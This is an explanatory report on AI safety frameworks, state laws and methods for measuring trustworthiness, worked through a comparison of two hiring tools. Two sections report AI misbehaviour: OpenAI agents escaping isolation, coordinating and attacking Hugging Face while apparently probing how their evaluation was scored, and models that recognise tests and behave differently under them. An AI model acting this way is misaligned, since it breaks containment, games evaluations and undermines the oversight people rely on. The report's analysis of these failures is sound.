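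Anthropic replaced the promise with more disclosure. Anthropic (2026) presents the new policy as an improvement in transparency and accountability. The policy calls for published safety goals and for Risk Reports every three to six months. In these reports, the company must estimate the risk from all its deployed models and explain its decisions to continue. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of the reports.

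In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but that gives outsiders much less to rely on than a duty to pause would. Under the old policy, they could check a decision against a rule the company had set for itself, whereas now they have to judge whether a Risk Report is convincing, though they may have better evidence for doing so.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have created a durable alternative.

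### What California and New York require developers to publish

Two US states now legally require some AI developers to publish information about how they manage risk. Most of the rules in California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and any outside evaluators' role in it.

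New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, whereas under the EU's code developers give theirs to the Commission's AI Office. The Act requires developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the public does not automatically see those reports.

Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A hiring tool could unfairly reject a million women without posing a catastrophic risk under this definition, because the harm would result from many separate decisions.

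Developers have responded to the legal requirements by writing additional documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, which uses thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage to define catastrophic risk. Its own policy uses the term only for far worse events, so readers have to check which document's definition a company is using when it calls a risk catastrophic.

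California can fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks. The fines make developers' promises more credible, but they also give developers a reason to promise less. A violation is much harder to prove against a company that wrote "we may consider pausing" than against one that wrote "we will pause".

### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted areas. Each criterion gets a score from 0 per cent, if the framework does not mention the subject, to 100 per cent, and firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two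 others reviewed it.

| | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating them | Treating them | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
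| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row is for an imaginary company that copied the best company's practice on each criterion. It would score three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by adopting what their competitors already do. Even this company would get only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risks, possibly because nobody has yet developed good methods.

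The frameworks are weakest in how they define risk. No company states how much risk it accepts as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but does not say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. No company sets a firm numerical target for its safeguards either, such as requiring that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to bypass them succeed. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk.

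Under several frameworks, developers also judge risk relative to competitors' models. Google DeepMind introduced such a provision in version 3.0 of its framework, and Meta's critical threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If one developer releases a dangerous model, the next can argue that a similar model adds little risk, which lowers the standard for everyone.

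The scores measure what companies have written. A framework could earn points for having a threshold that is far too high to catch anything, and a company could ignore a framework that scores well. The researchers note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the documentation its framework had promised. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2, so they include credit for the pause commitment that the company has since removed. (A review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also counts Anthropic among the eight of twelve developers with conditions for halting in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.)

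The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is broader. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which range from test results to whistleblower protection. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The two assessments therefore agree on the top companies but differ on whether Meta or Google DeepMind has the better framework. The panel members chose their own weights for the indicators. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. The overall grade therefore partly reflects agreement with the institute.

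Companies have replied to the index only in general terms, without addressing particular criteria. After the December 2025 edition, an OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the company tests its models rigorously, internally and with independent experts. Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance "at pace with capabilities", according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automated response.

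### Models that guess when they do not know

Even a perfect framework for catastrophic risk would leave out much of what ordinary users need to know. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model can answer or decline. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The results below come from the firm's reports *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

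| Model | Developer | Share guessed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

All four models almost certainly belong to the same legal class. LexisNexis, citing the research institute Epoch AI, reported in February 2025 that several flagship models had already passed 10²⁵ training operations, and these four are much more recent flagships. Their class is inferred from their generation and ability because the test results do not include training totals. If the inference is correct, the classification does not reflect an almost fifteenfold difference in how often the models guess. None of the three developers' frameworks has a threshold for guessing either.

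The percentages should also be read with care, because they leave out the questions a model answered correctly. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest, or about six questions. Another gets 40 right and guesses wrongly on 11 per cent of the rest, or about seven. A user who can check the answers might prefer the first model, while one who needs to know when to look elsewhere might prefer the second.

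The figures give the employer a reason to test whether the hiring tools invent information, since a model that guesses might fill in a qualification that a CV does not mention. But answering factual questions and reading CVs are different tasks, and Tool B's provider may have added checks that Tool A's provider left out. The employer would have to give both tools CVs with missing information and count how often each tool makes something up.

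### Which framework would have registered the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

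Each kind of framework would have registered a different part of this risk beforehand, or none of it:

| Framework | What it would have registered |
|---|---|
| Risk class under the AI Act | Nothing, because nobody intended this use |
| Computing threshold | At most, that the underlying model was probably very capable |
| Canada's impact questionnaire | Nothing, because it covers decisions about people |
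| NIST or ISO risk process | The risk, if someone thought to list it |
| EU Code of Practice | Cyberattacks and loss of control, which are always on its list |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The ability to carry out cyberattacks, and less clearly the agents' independence |

The Code of Practice comes closest, because it covers what a model tends to do and what it has access to, as well as what it can do. It may not apply to this case, however, because the AI Act excludes much of the research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

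OpenAI's framework tracks cybersecurity, so it could have flagged the model's ability to break into other systems. It puts the ability to act independently over long periods in a separate group of "research categories", which the company is still studying and which do not have the same thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, an early version of the framework included dedicated work on finding new categories of risk, but the later version they scored had no equivalent commitment.

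Another weakness is that a framework built around the decision to release a model can come too late to prevent harm during testing. In its July index, which used evidence collected up to 3 June, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before allowing it widely.

Most evaluations measure the ability of one model, but this incident involved hundreds of agents that were in contact when they should not have been. A developer could correctly find that a model was capable of an attack, decide that isolation was a sufficient safeguard, and satisfy its framework on both counts. To know how far to trust the isolation, the developer would also need to measure how often it fails when many agents are running at once.

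## Measuring trustworthiness one property at a time

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not specify the levels. The Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Before an employer can compare two hiring tools on any of these properties, someone has to decide what the property means for that use, how to test it and which result is good enough.

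### From a property to a threshold

Suppose the employer wants to know how robust Tools A and B are. It has to make the general word more specific in several steps:

| Step | Choice for the hiring tools |
|---|---|
| Property | Robustness |
| Criterion | The layout of a CV should not affect who gets an interview |
| Indicator | The share of applicants whose result changes with the layout |
| Test | Submit 500 old applications twice, with the same text in two layouts |
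| Threshold | No more than 1 per cent |

In this test, the result changes for 40 applicants with Tool A (8 per cent) and for 2 with Tool B (0.4 per cent). Tool A clearly fails. Tool B's measured rate is below the threshold, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4 per cent, so the employer needs a larger test to be confident that it passes.

A different choice at any step could change the verdict. If the criterion covered only fonts, Tool A might pass. The employer should therefore write down all five choices before it sees any results.

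### VDE's ratings from A to G

VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, has a method that covers most of these steps. VDE (2022) modelled its scale on the energy labels for household appliances, which run from A to G. The full method, VDE SPEC 90012, appears in a document by Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. VCIO stands for its four levels:

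- **Values** are the general concerns: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability.
- **Criteria** say what fulfilling a value involves. Reliability has one criterion for a system's design and another for its operation.
- **Indicators** are questions about a criterion, such as whether the provider's monitoring can cope with changing conditions.
- **Observables** are the possible answers, each with a letter. Continuous monitoring and testing under all the intended conditions earns an A, occasional testing earns an F, and neither earns a G.

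The assessor converts the letters into numbers, from 0 for A to 6 for G. The assessor then averages the indicators under each criterion and rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up to the worse letter. Suppose Tool B's provider gets a B for monitoring and an E for its plans in case the tool fails. The average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, which rounds to 3, so the criterion gets a D. The assessor then averages the criteria in the same way to get a letter for each value.

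Some indicators are important enough to override the average. A G on a "negative anchor" indicator gives the whole criterion a G, while an A on a "positive anchor" gives it an A. If a system has several parts, such as two sets of training data, the worst part determines the indicator's letter.

The employer would get five letters for each tool and could see that one did better on privacy and the other on transparency. The letters do not depend on how risky the product is. The method does not set minimum letters, but buyers and public bodies can set their own.

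The comparison with energy labels is limited because a refrigerator's label shows how much electricity it used in a test, while many of VDE's indicators concern what the provider has documented or how the provider works. In the employer's earlier test, Tool A found only 22 of 40 strong candidates with career breaks. Its provider could still earn an A for monitoring if it tracked that failure continuously.

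### Sandia's maturity model

A different approach is to rate how much is known about a system. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) does this for one system and one task at a time. Most of its authors work at Sandia, a US national laboratory. The model has five dimensions, each with four levels: not addressed, basic, systematic and comprehensive. A system must meet every requirement of a level to reach it.

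They demonstrated the model on ChatGPT with GPT-4, which answered questions about nuclear science, and on PhaseNet, which identifies earthquake waves in ground-sensor data.

| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT reached only level 2 for performance. It did well on a general science test, but nobody had tested it systematically on nuclear science, and it gave users no measure of its uncertainty. PhaseNet reached level 3 because its developers had tested it on the relevant Italian earthquake data, where it found 80 per cent of the signals, give or take 5 percentage points. They had also measured some of its bias, but not its robustness, so it stayed at level 1 on that dimension.

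A system can reach a high level without performing well. Tool A could reach level 3 for performance if a careful test showed that it found exactly half of the strong candidates, so an employer should read the levels alongside the test results. The levels also show where evidence is missing. Level 3 for safety and security requires tests in which people try to misuse or attack the system, so neither hiring tool could reach it until someone has tried hiding instructions in a CV.

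Steinmetz and colleagues accept that some of the criteria are subjective. They report one set of scores for each demonstration, so it is unclear whether a second expert would have chosen the same levels.

### The Eticas taxonomy

In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) cite a count of at least 74 lists of AI risks and object that almost all of them only name the risks. Their company, Eticas, audits AI systems. Its taxonomy has 70 risks in ten categories and separates each risk from its "mechanisms", the ways the risk can occur. One risk is worse outcomes for protected groups. Its mechanisms include barriers for people with disabilities and combined disadvantages, such as those an older woman who trained abroad might face.

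An auditor tests a mechanism, calculates a result, converts it to a severity from 0 to 5, and turns the worst severity into a grade from A to E. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with tests for leaks of email addresses by a 2023 version of GPT-4. The tests differed in how many examples of such a leak the model saw first.

| Examples shown first | Trials with a leak | Severity |
|---|---|---|
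| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The model gets an E, with a note that the problem is "systemic" because two of the three results were serious. The most useful finding is that the model protected the addresses until someone showed it one example of a leak, which the average leak rate of 45 per cent would not show.

The thresholds depend on how the model got the addresses. In this test, they were in text that a user had supplied, so severity 5 starts at a leak rate of 60 per cent. For addresses that a model memorised during training, the threshold is lower, at 30 per cent, because the people concerned have no way of knowing about the exposure.

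Eticas took these results from a public benchmark instead of auditing a live system. It calls the thresholds a first pass, and has published those for this example but keeps the others private. If Tool A's provider advertised a C for fairness, applicants could not look up how large a gap between women and men the grade allows.

### Translating the AI Act into benchmarks

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, took the duties that the AI Act places on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, translated them into technical requirements, and chose existing benchmarks for the requirements they could measure. One robustness benchmark, for example, uses slightly altered yes-or-no questions. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), the suite has about 27 benchmarks.

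The researchers tested 12 language models. The smaller ones generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models struggled with diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The researchers suggest that developers focused on ability at the expense of other properties.

Benchmark scores cannot establish whether a model fully complies with the Act, though *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* reports that none of the 12 models did. Guldimann and colleagues note that the Act asks for "appropriate" explainability without saying how much is enough, which makes it hard to draw a conclusion from any score. They also state that their results are not legally binding. Their suite combines duties that apply to different kinds of systems and models, and few products would have all of them.

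A newer test had a similar result. Nachez reports in *With LARA, the regulatory risk of LLMs becomes an audit artifact* that the research foundation Aithos tested 12 major models against the AI Act and EU data protection law in May 2026. None passed, and some broke the rules in up to 93 per cent of the cases.

### AILuminate's safety grades

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Testers send a system thousands of prompts on 12 hazards, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm, and specialised AI models judge which responses break the rules. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines the grades and gives results for 15 systems:

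| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% | None |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's share | 4, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 8, including GPT-4o |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 2, including Mistral Large |
| Poor | More than 3 times | OLMo 7B |

These systems date from 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers more recent ones and says that several leading models were rated "Very Good" or "Good" in normal use. Every model in the report did worse when testers used prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

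Every grade except "Excellent" depends on how a chatbot compares with a reference, which MLCommons builds from the two safest small models whose weights anyone can download. A chatbot that breaks the rules in 1.5 per cent of its responses is graded "Good" if the reference does so in 2 per cent. If better small models brought the reference down to 0.8 per cent, the same chatbot would be graded "Fair".

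Testing a whole system also matters because a model's grade may not apply to a hiring tool built on it. In these results, Mistral Large was graded "Fair" by itself and "Good" with a filter on its output.

MLCommons keeps 12,000 of its prompts in each language private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the official test. The benchmark covers only single exchanges and excludes bias, which MLCommons says takes longer or repeated interactions to test. An "Excellent" grade therefore does not measure how a hiring tool treats women.

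### The reliability of agents

Most benchmarks report how often a system succeeds on average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how dependable AI agents are apart from that average. They used 12 measures in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
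- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions, a tool fails or data arrive in another format.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm that does.

To measure consistency of results, the researchers ran each task five times and calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Suppose one agent always completes six out of ten tasks and always fails the other four, while another completes every task three times out of five. The first agent's consistency score is 1, and a user can learn which tasks to give it. The second agent's score is 0.04, even though both agents succeed 60 per cent of the time.

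The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer service tasks for an airline. Reliability improved much less than accuracy over that period, rising moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones.

The four groups of measures did not improve together. Newer models had better-calibrated confidence and broke fewer rules, but their results still varied from run to run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failing tools well, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions.

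Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety, so their results may not hold for other kinds of work. Google DeepMind has since introduced a simpler test of whether models get easy questions right every time. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) reports that a competitor's model got the top score, 92.4 per cent. Such a test is demanding because even a model with a 99.9 per cent chance of answering a question correctly has only about a 90 per cent chance of doing so 100 times in a row.

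An employer can run the same kind of check on a hiring tool by submitting each application five times. If the tool selects someone for an interview in three of the five runs, that person's result depends partly on luck.

### Fairness for Tools A and B

A common way to measure fairness in hiring is to compare how often a tool selects women and men. Suppose the employer tests each tool on a separate set of applications from 200 women and 200 men.

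| | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio of the rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 36 of 200 (18%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.90 | 0.60 to 1.35 |
| Tool B | 22 of 200 (11%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.55 | 0.34 to 0.89 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the tool selected women and men equally often. The interval shows which true ratios are reasonably compatible with the results. For Tool A, the employer first calculates the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

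s = √(1/36 − 1/200 + 1/40 − 1/200) ≈ 0.207

It then divides and multiplies 0.90 by e^(1.96 × 0.207), which is about 1.5.

Tool A's interval includes 1, so the test does not show that the tool treats women and men differently. It does not show equal treatment either, because the results are also compatible with a ratio of 0.60. Tool B's whole interval is below 1, which is good evidence that it selects women less often than men. Under a rule of thumb from US employment practice, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Tool B's ratio is well below that level and Tool A's is above it, but both intervals include 0.80, so neither result is conclusive by that standard.

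The two intervals overlap between 0.60 and 0.89. To test whether the tools differ, the employer should calculate an interval for the comparison itself, because this overlap doesn't show whether they differ or are equally fair. Tool A's ratio is 1.64 times Tool B's, with an interval from 0.87 to 3.07. This interval includes 1, so the tools might not differ at all, though a large difference is also possible.

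More applications would narrow the range. If the selection rates stayed the same, the intervals would be:

| Women and men tested per tool | Tool A | Tool B | A's ratio divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of each | 0.60 to 1.35 | 0.34 to 0.89 | 0.87 to 3.07 |
| 400 of each | 0.68 to 1.20 | 0.39 to 0.77 | 1.05 to 2.55 |
| 800 of each | 0.73 to 1.10 | 0.43 to 0.70 | 1.19 to 2.24 |

With 400 of each, the tools' intervals still overlap, but the last column shows that the ratios differ. Quadrupling the number of applications roughly halves the width of the intervals. Testing both tools on the same applications would usually also make the comparison more precise, because differences between the two sets of applicants would no longer affect it.

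### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Tool A looks fairer on this measure, although it missed far more of the strong candidates with career breaks in the employer's earlier test, because the ratio does not depend on who is qualified. Suppose experienced recruiters considered 20 of the women and 40 of the men in each set to be strong candidates.

| | Strong women selected | Strong men selected | Other women selected | Other men selected |
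|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 24 | 2 |
| Tool B | 15 of 20 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 7 | 10 |

Tool A selects almost as many women as men, but it often picks weaker women over stronger ones. This could happen if its provider had raised all women's scores to even out the totals. The extra points would get interviews for some weaker women with unbroken careers, while many strong women with career breaks would still score too low. Tool B gives strong women and strong men the same chance of an interview.

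Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. Both calculations are correct, but "fairness" can mean equal selection rates or equal chances for qualified people, and the employer has to decide which it means. The second measure is also unreliable if the recruiters underrated women, because more than 20 of the women were then strong, and Tool B's equal percentages would leave out the ones the recruiters overlooked. The numbers are also small, so Tool A's true rate for strong women could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent.

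Published benchmarks have similar problems. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy rose considerably without the faulty tasks. The models' confidence also matched their success better, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Guldimann and colleagues surveyed benchmarks for COMPL-AI and found that the tests of ability were comprehensive, but that others, including those for privacy, were often simplistic and inconclusive.

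A robustness score can also be misleading. Rabanser and colleagues calculate theirs by dividing an agent's accuracy after a change by its accuracy before it. If a new layout made Tool A wrongly reject 15 people it had judged correctly and correct its mistakes about 15 others, its accuracy would stay the same. It would get a perfect score even though 30 results had changed. The employer's layout test avoids this problem by counting changed results. Artificial Analysis includes a comparable check in its Decision Index, which covers decisions about résumés, among others. The check tests whether a model's decision stays the same when someone rewords the options or changes their order.

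Explanations need a separate test because, as Steinmetz and colleagues warn, language models often give explanations that do not match how they produced their answers. Tool B lists what counted against each applicant, but the list could be plausible and wrong. If the tool says that a missing certificate lowered someone's ranking, the employer can add the certificate to the application and see whether the ranking rises.

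In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose assessing the tests as well as the system. Evaluators would check that each test measures the intended property, that repeated measurements agree, and that others can reproduce the result. They would also check for contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions during training. If the contamination measure reached 0.40, they would discard the result and mark that part as not measured, which is better than giving it a zero. The researchers have not yet tried the whole scheme in practice.

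### Models that recognise a test

Even a valid test can give the wrong result if a system behaves differently during testing. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it to. In the July 2026 incident, METR found that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to learn how their evaluation was scored, which suggests that they had recognised it as an evaluation.

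Test applications can be easy to recognise. They may name companies that do not exist, or come in pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex. A hiring tool built on a capable model might treat these applications more evenly than real ones, in which case the test results would overstate its fairness.

An employer can check for this by submitting the same old applications twice, once as an obvious test and once among the day's real applications, without using the test copies to make decisions. If the results differ more than they do between ordinary repeat runs, the tool is responding to the setting. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that the tool behaves the same in both settings, since the model may have recognised the test both times.

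### Properties that resist measurement

Some properties have no good test. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* lists no technical benchmark for human agency in the COMPL-AI suite. The suite's principles also exclude accountability, because the Act mentions it without defining it.

For accountability, an assessor can look at records. Raza and colleagues suggest documentation of the model and its data, a history of versions and changes, access controls, and a process for reporting incidents. These show that someone could trace a decision, but not that anyone does. Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish between the values that developers intend, the values they build into a system, and the values that people see realised in practice. A complaints policy is evidence of intended values, and a log of which version ranked each applicant is evidence of values built into the system.

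To measure accountability, the third property, the employer could run a drill. It picks 20 people whom Tool A rejected three months ago and asks the provider which version ranked them, what information it used and who can correct a mistake. If the provider can answer for only 8 of them, its records are not good enough, regardless of its written policy. The result measures only the provider's ability to trace decisions, which is one part of accountability. The employer can't learn whether anyone will accept responsibility for a mistake until a real one occurs.

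Human oversight is partly measurable. In a training exercise, the employer could move 50 strong candidates to the bottom of Tool A's rankings and count how many the recruiters still pick out. A low number would show that their review has little effect. A high number is less informative, because recruiters who know about the exercise may pay closer attention than usual.

Effects on society are even harder to measure, since they may not appear in any single employer's data. A woman whom Tool A ranks too low can apply elsewhere if only one company uses it. But if most companies in her field use it, she may be rejected everywhere she applies for the same reason, even though each company's test results look the same as before. The available evidence is indirect, such as the tool's market share and surveys of how long people with career breaks take to find work.

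## Turning many measurements into a decision

After an employer has tested two hiring tools one property at a time, it still has to choose between them. Suppose both providers have released new versions since the employer's first tests. Tool B now finds more of the strong candidates, and Tool A has started to give reasons for its rankings. The employer scores both tools from 0 to 100 on four properties:

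| Property | Meaning of the score | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Percentage of strong candidates found | 80 | 92 |
| Robustness | Percentage of applicants whose result survives a set of harmless changes to the CV | 75 | 85 |
| Fairness | Women's selection rate as a percentage of men's | 90 | 55 |
| Explainability | Percentage of stated reasons that prove accurate when tested | 70 | 80 |

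Tool B is better on three properties, and Tool A is much better on the fourth, so the employer needs a rule for combining the scores.

### Rules for combining scores

The most common rule is a weighted sum. The employer gives the properties weights that add up to 1, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. It could also use the geometric mean (here, the fourth root of the product of the four scores) or set a floor that every score must reach. Another option is a Pareto comparison, which removes a tool only if another is at least as good on every property and better on at least one.

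| Rule | Tool A | Tool B | Choice | Value judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 78.75 | 78 | A | A point of accuracy is worth a point of fairness |
| Weights of 0.1 for fairness and 0.3 for each of the others | 76.5 | 82.6 | B | A point of accuracy is worth three points of fairness |
| Geometric mean | 78.4 | 76.6 | A | Strengths make up for weaknesses, but less so when a score is low |
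| Lowest score | 70 | 55 | A | Only the worst property matters |
| Floor of 60 on every property | Passes | Fails | A | Nothing makes up for a score below 60 |
| Number of properties won | 1 | 3 | B | The size of a lead does not matter |
| Pareto comparison | Stays | Stays | None | Every property on the list matters, and no others do |

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries, explains that a weight in a weighted sum is a rate of exchange between scores, though people often think of it as a measure of importance. If accuracy has a weight of 0.3 and fairness has 0.1, a provider could let women's selection rate fall from 90 to 60 per cent of men's and make up for it with 10 extra points of accuracy. An employer that would refuse this exchange should not use those weights.

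The choice between the tools is close. If the other three properties share the remaining weight equally, Tool A wins whenever fairness has a weight above about 0.23.

Taking the lowest score fits NIST's view that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, but it discards most of the evidence. A tool that scored 71 on everything would rank above Tool A, even though Tool A is better on three of the four properties.

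A floor lets the employer rule out a bad exchange without ignoring the other scores, but the employer still has to decide how to handle uncertainty. If it tested 200 women and 200 men, as before, Tool B's true fairness score could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 89. The employer might exclude any tool whose range isn't entirely above 60, which protects applicants, or only tools whose range is entirely below 60, which protects providers. Tool B would stay under the second policy.

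A Pareto comparison requires no weights, but the result depends on which properties are compared. If fairness were left out, Tool B would be better on every property and the employer would drop Tool A.

How the employer measures fairness can matter more than any of these rules. Suppose Tool A finds 60 per cent of the strong women and 90 per cent of the strong men, while Tool B finds 92 per cent of each. If the fairness score compared these rates instead, Tool A would get 67 and Tool B would get 100. Tool B would then be better on all four properties, so no set of weights could favour Tool A.

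### Drawing the weights at random

An employer that can't agree on weights could try many sets of them. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, calls this preference sampling. It has four steps:

1. A computer draws a random set of weights that add up to 1.
2. It calculates a weighted sum for each system and records the winner.
3. It repeats this thousands of times.
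4. Each system's score is the percentage of draws it won.

The user can tilt the draws towards a property, and can make them vary less if confident about the weights.

Steinle, of the US research organisation MITRE, tried the method on two published sets of test results for language models. TrustLLM covers 21 models and six measured properties, and DecodingTrust covers eight models and eight properties. Without a tilt, GPT-4 won 45 per cent of the draws on TrustLLM, and Llama 2 won 56 per cent on DecodingTrust. Tilting towards robustness made GPT-4 win on both sets, and tilting towards privacy made Llama 2 win on both.

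A Pareto comparison eliminated far fewer models, leaving at least 11 of the 21 on TrustLLM and 7 of the 8 on DecodingTrust. Only five of those 11 models and four of those 7 won any of up to 100 million draws.

However, the method counts only first places. The model Ernie had the second-highest average on TrustLLM but never won a draw. Open Assistant ranked 17th by average but won about 10 per cent of the draws, helped by the highest fairness score. Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalise models that often come second.

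For the hiring tools, the percentage can be calculated exactly. Tool A wins a draw if its 35-point lead in fairness, multiplied by the weight for fairness, is greater than the weighted sum of Tool B's leads of 12, 10 and 10 points. If every set of weights is equally likely, the chance of this is:

(35/47) × (35/45) × (35/45) ≈ 0.45

Tool B therefore wins 55 per cent of the draws, although Tool A wins with equal weights. These two seemingly neutral methods give opposite answers because Tool A wins less often but by larger margins. Tilting the draws to raise the average weight for fairness from 0.25 to 0.40 would give Tool A about 77 per cent of them. The employer still has to make a judgement about fairness when choosing the tilt. Preference sampling is more useful for showing how much a choice depends on the weights than for making it.

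### Spreading trust through a graph

*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) borrows two methods for ranking web pages, PageRank and TrustRank. It uses a graph that links requirements such as transparency to more specific aspects, and those aspects to the parts of an AI system. PageRank gives a high score to any item that many important items link to. TrustRank starts from "seed" items that people have chosen as trustworthy and passes their trust along the links until the scores settle.

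Papademas and colleagues hope that this will be less subjective than self-assessment, but people still draw the links and choose the seeds. In their invented example for technical robustness and safety, accuracy scored 0.18 when it was one of two seeds and 0 when they made fallback plans a seed instead, although the system's accuracy had not changed. They acknowledge that the choice of seeds is subjective and that they lacked detailed data on how real systems are built.

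The method does not use test results, so Tools A and B would get identical scores if they had the same parts, links and seeds, even though they scored 90 and 55 for fairness. The graph could still help the employer decide what to test first. For instance, if the ranking and the explanations both depend on the software that extracts text from a CV, an error in that software could affect both.

### Capping the total after a serious failure

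AgentAudit combines a weighted sum with a safeguard against hidden failures. Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, developed it in an internship programme at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. It examines the record of what an AI agent did during a task and scores ten modules from 0 to 100:

| Module | Weight of each |
|---|---|
| Instruction integrity, tool correctness | 0.15 |
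| Planner, tool selection, tool invocation, alignment | 0.10 |
| Memory, tool faithfulness, security | 0.08 |
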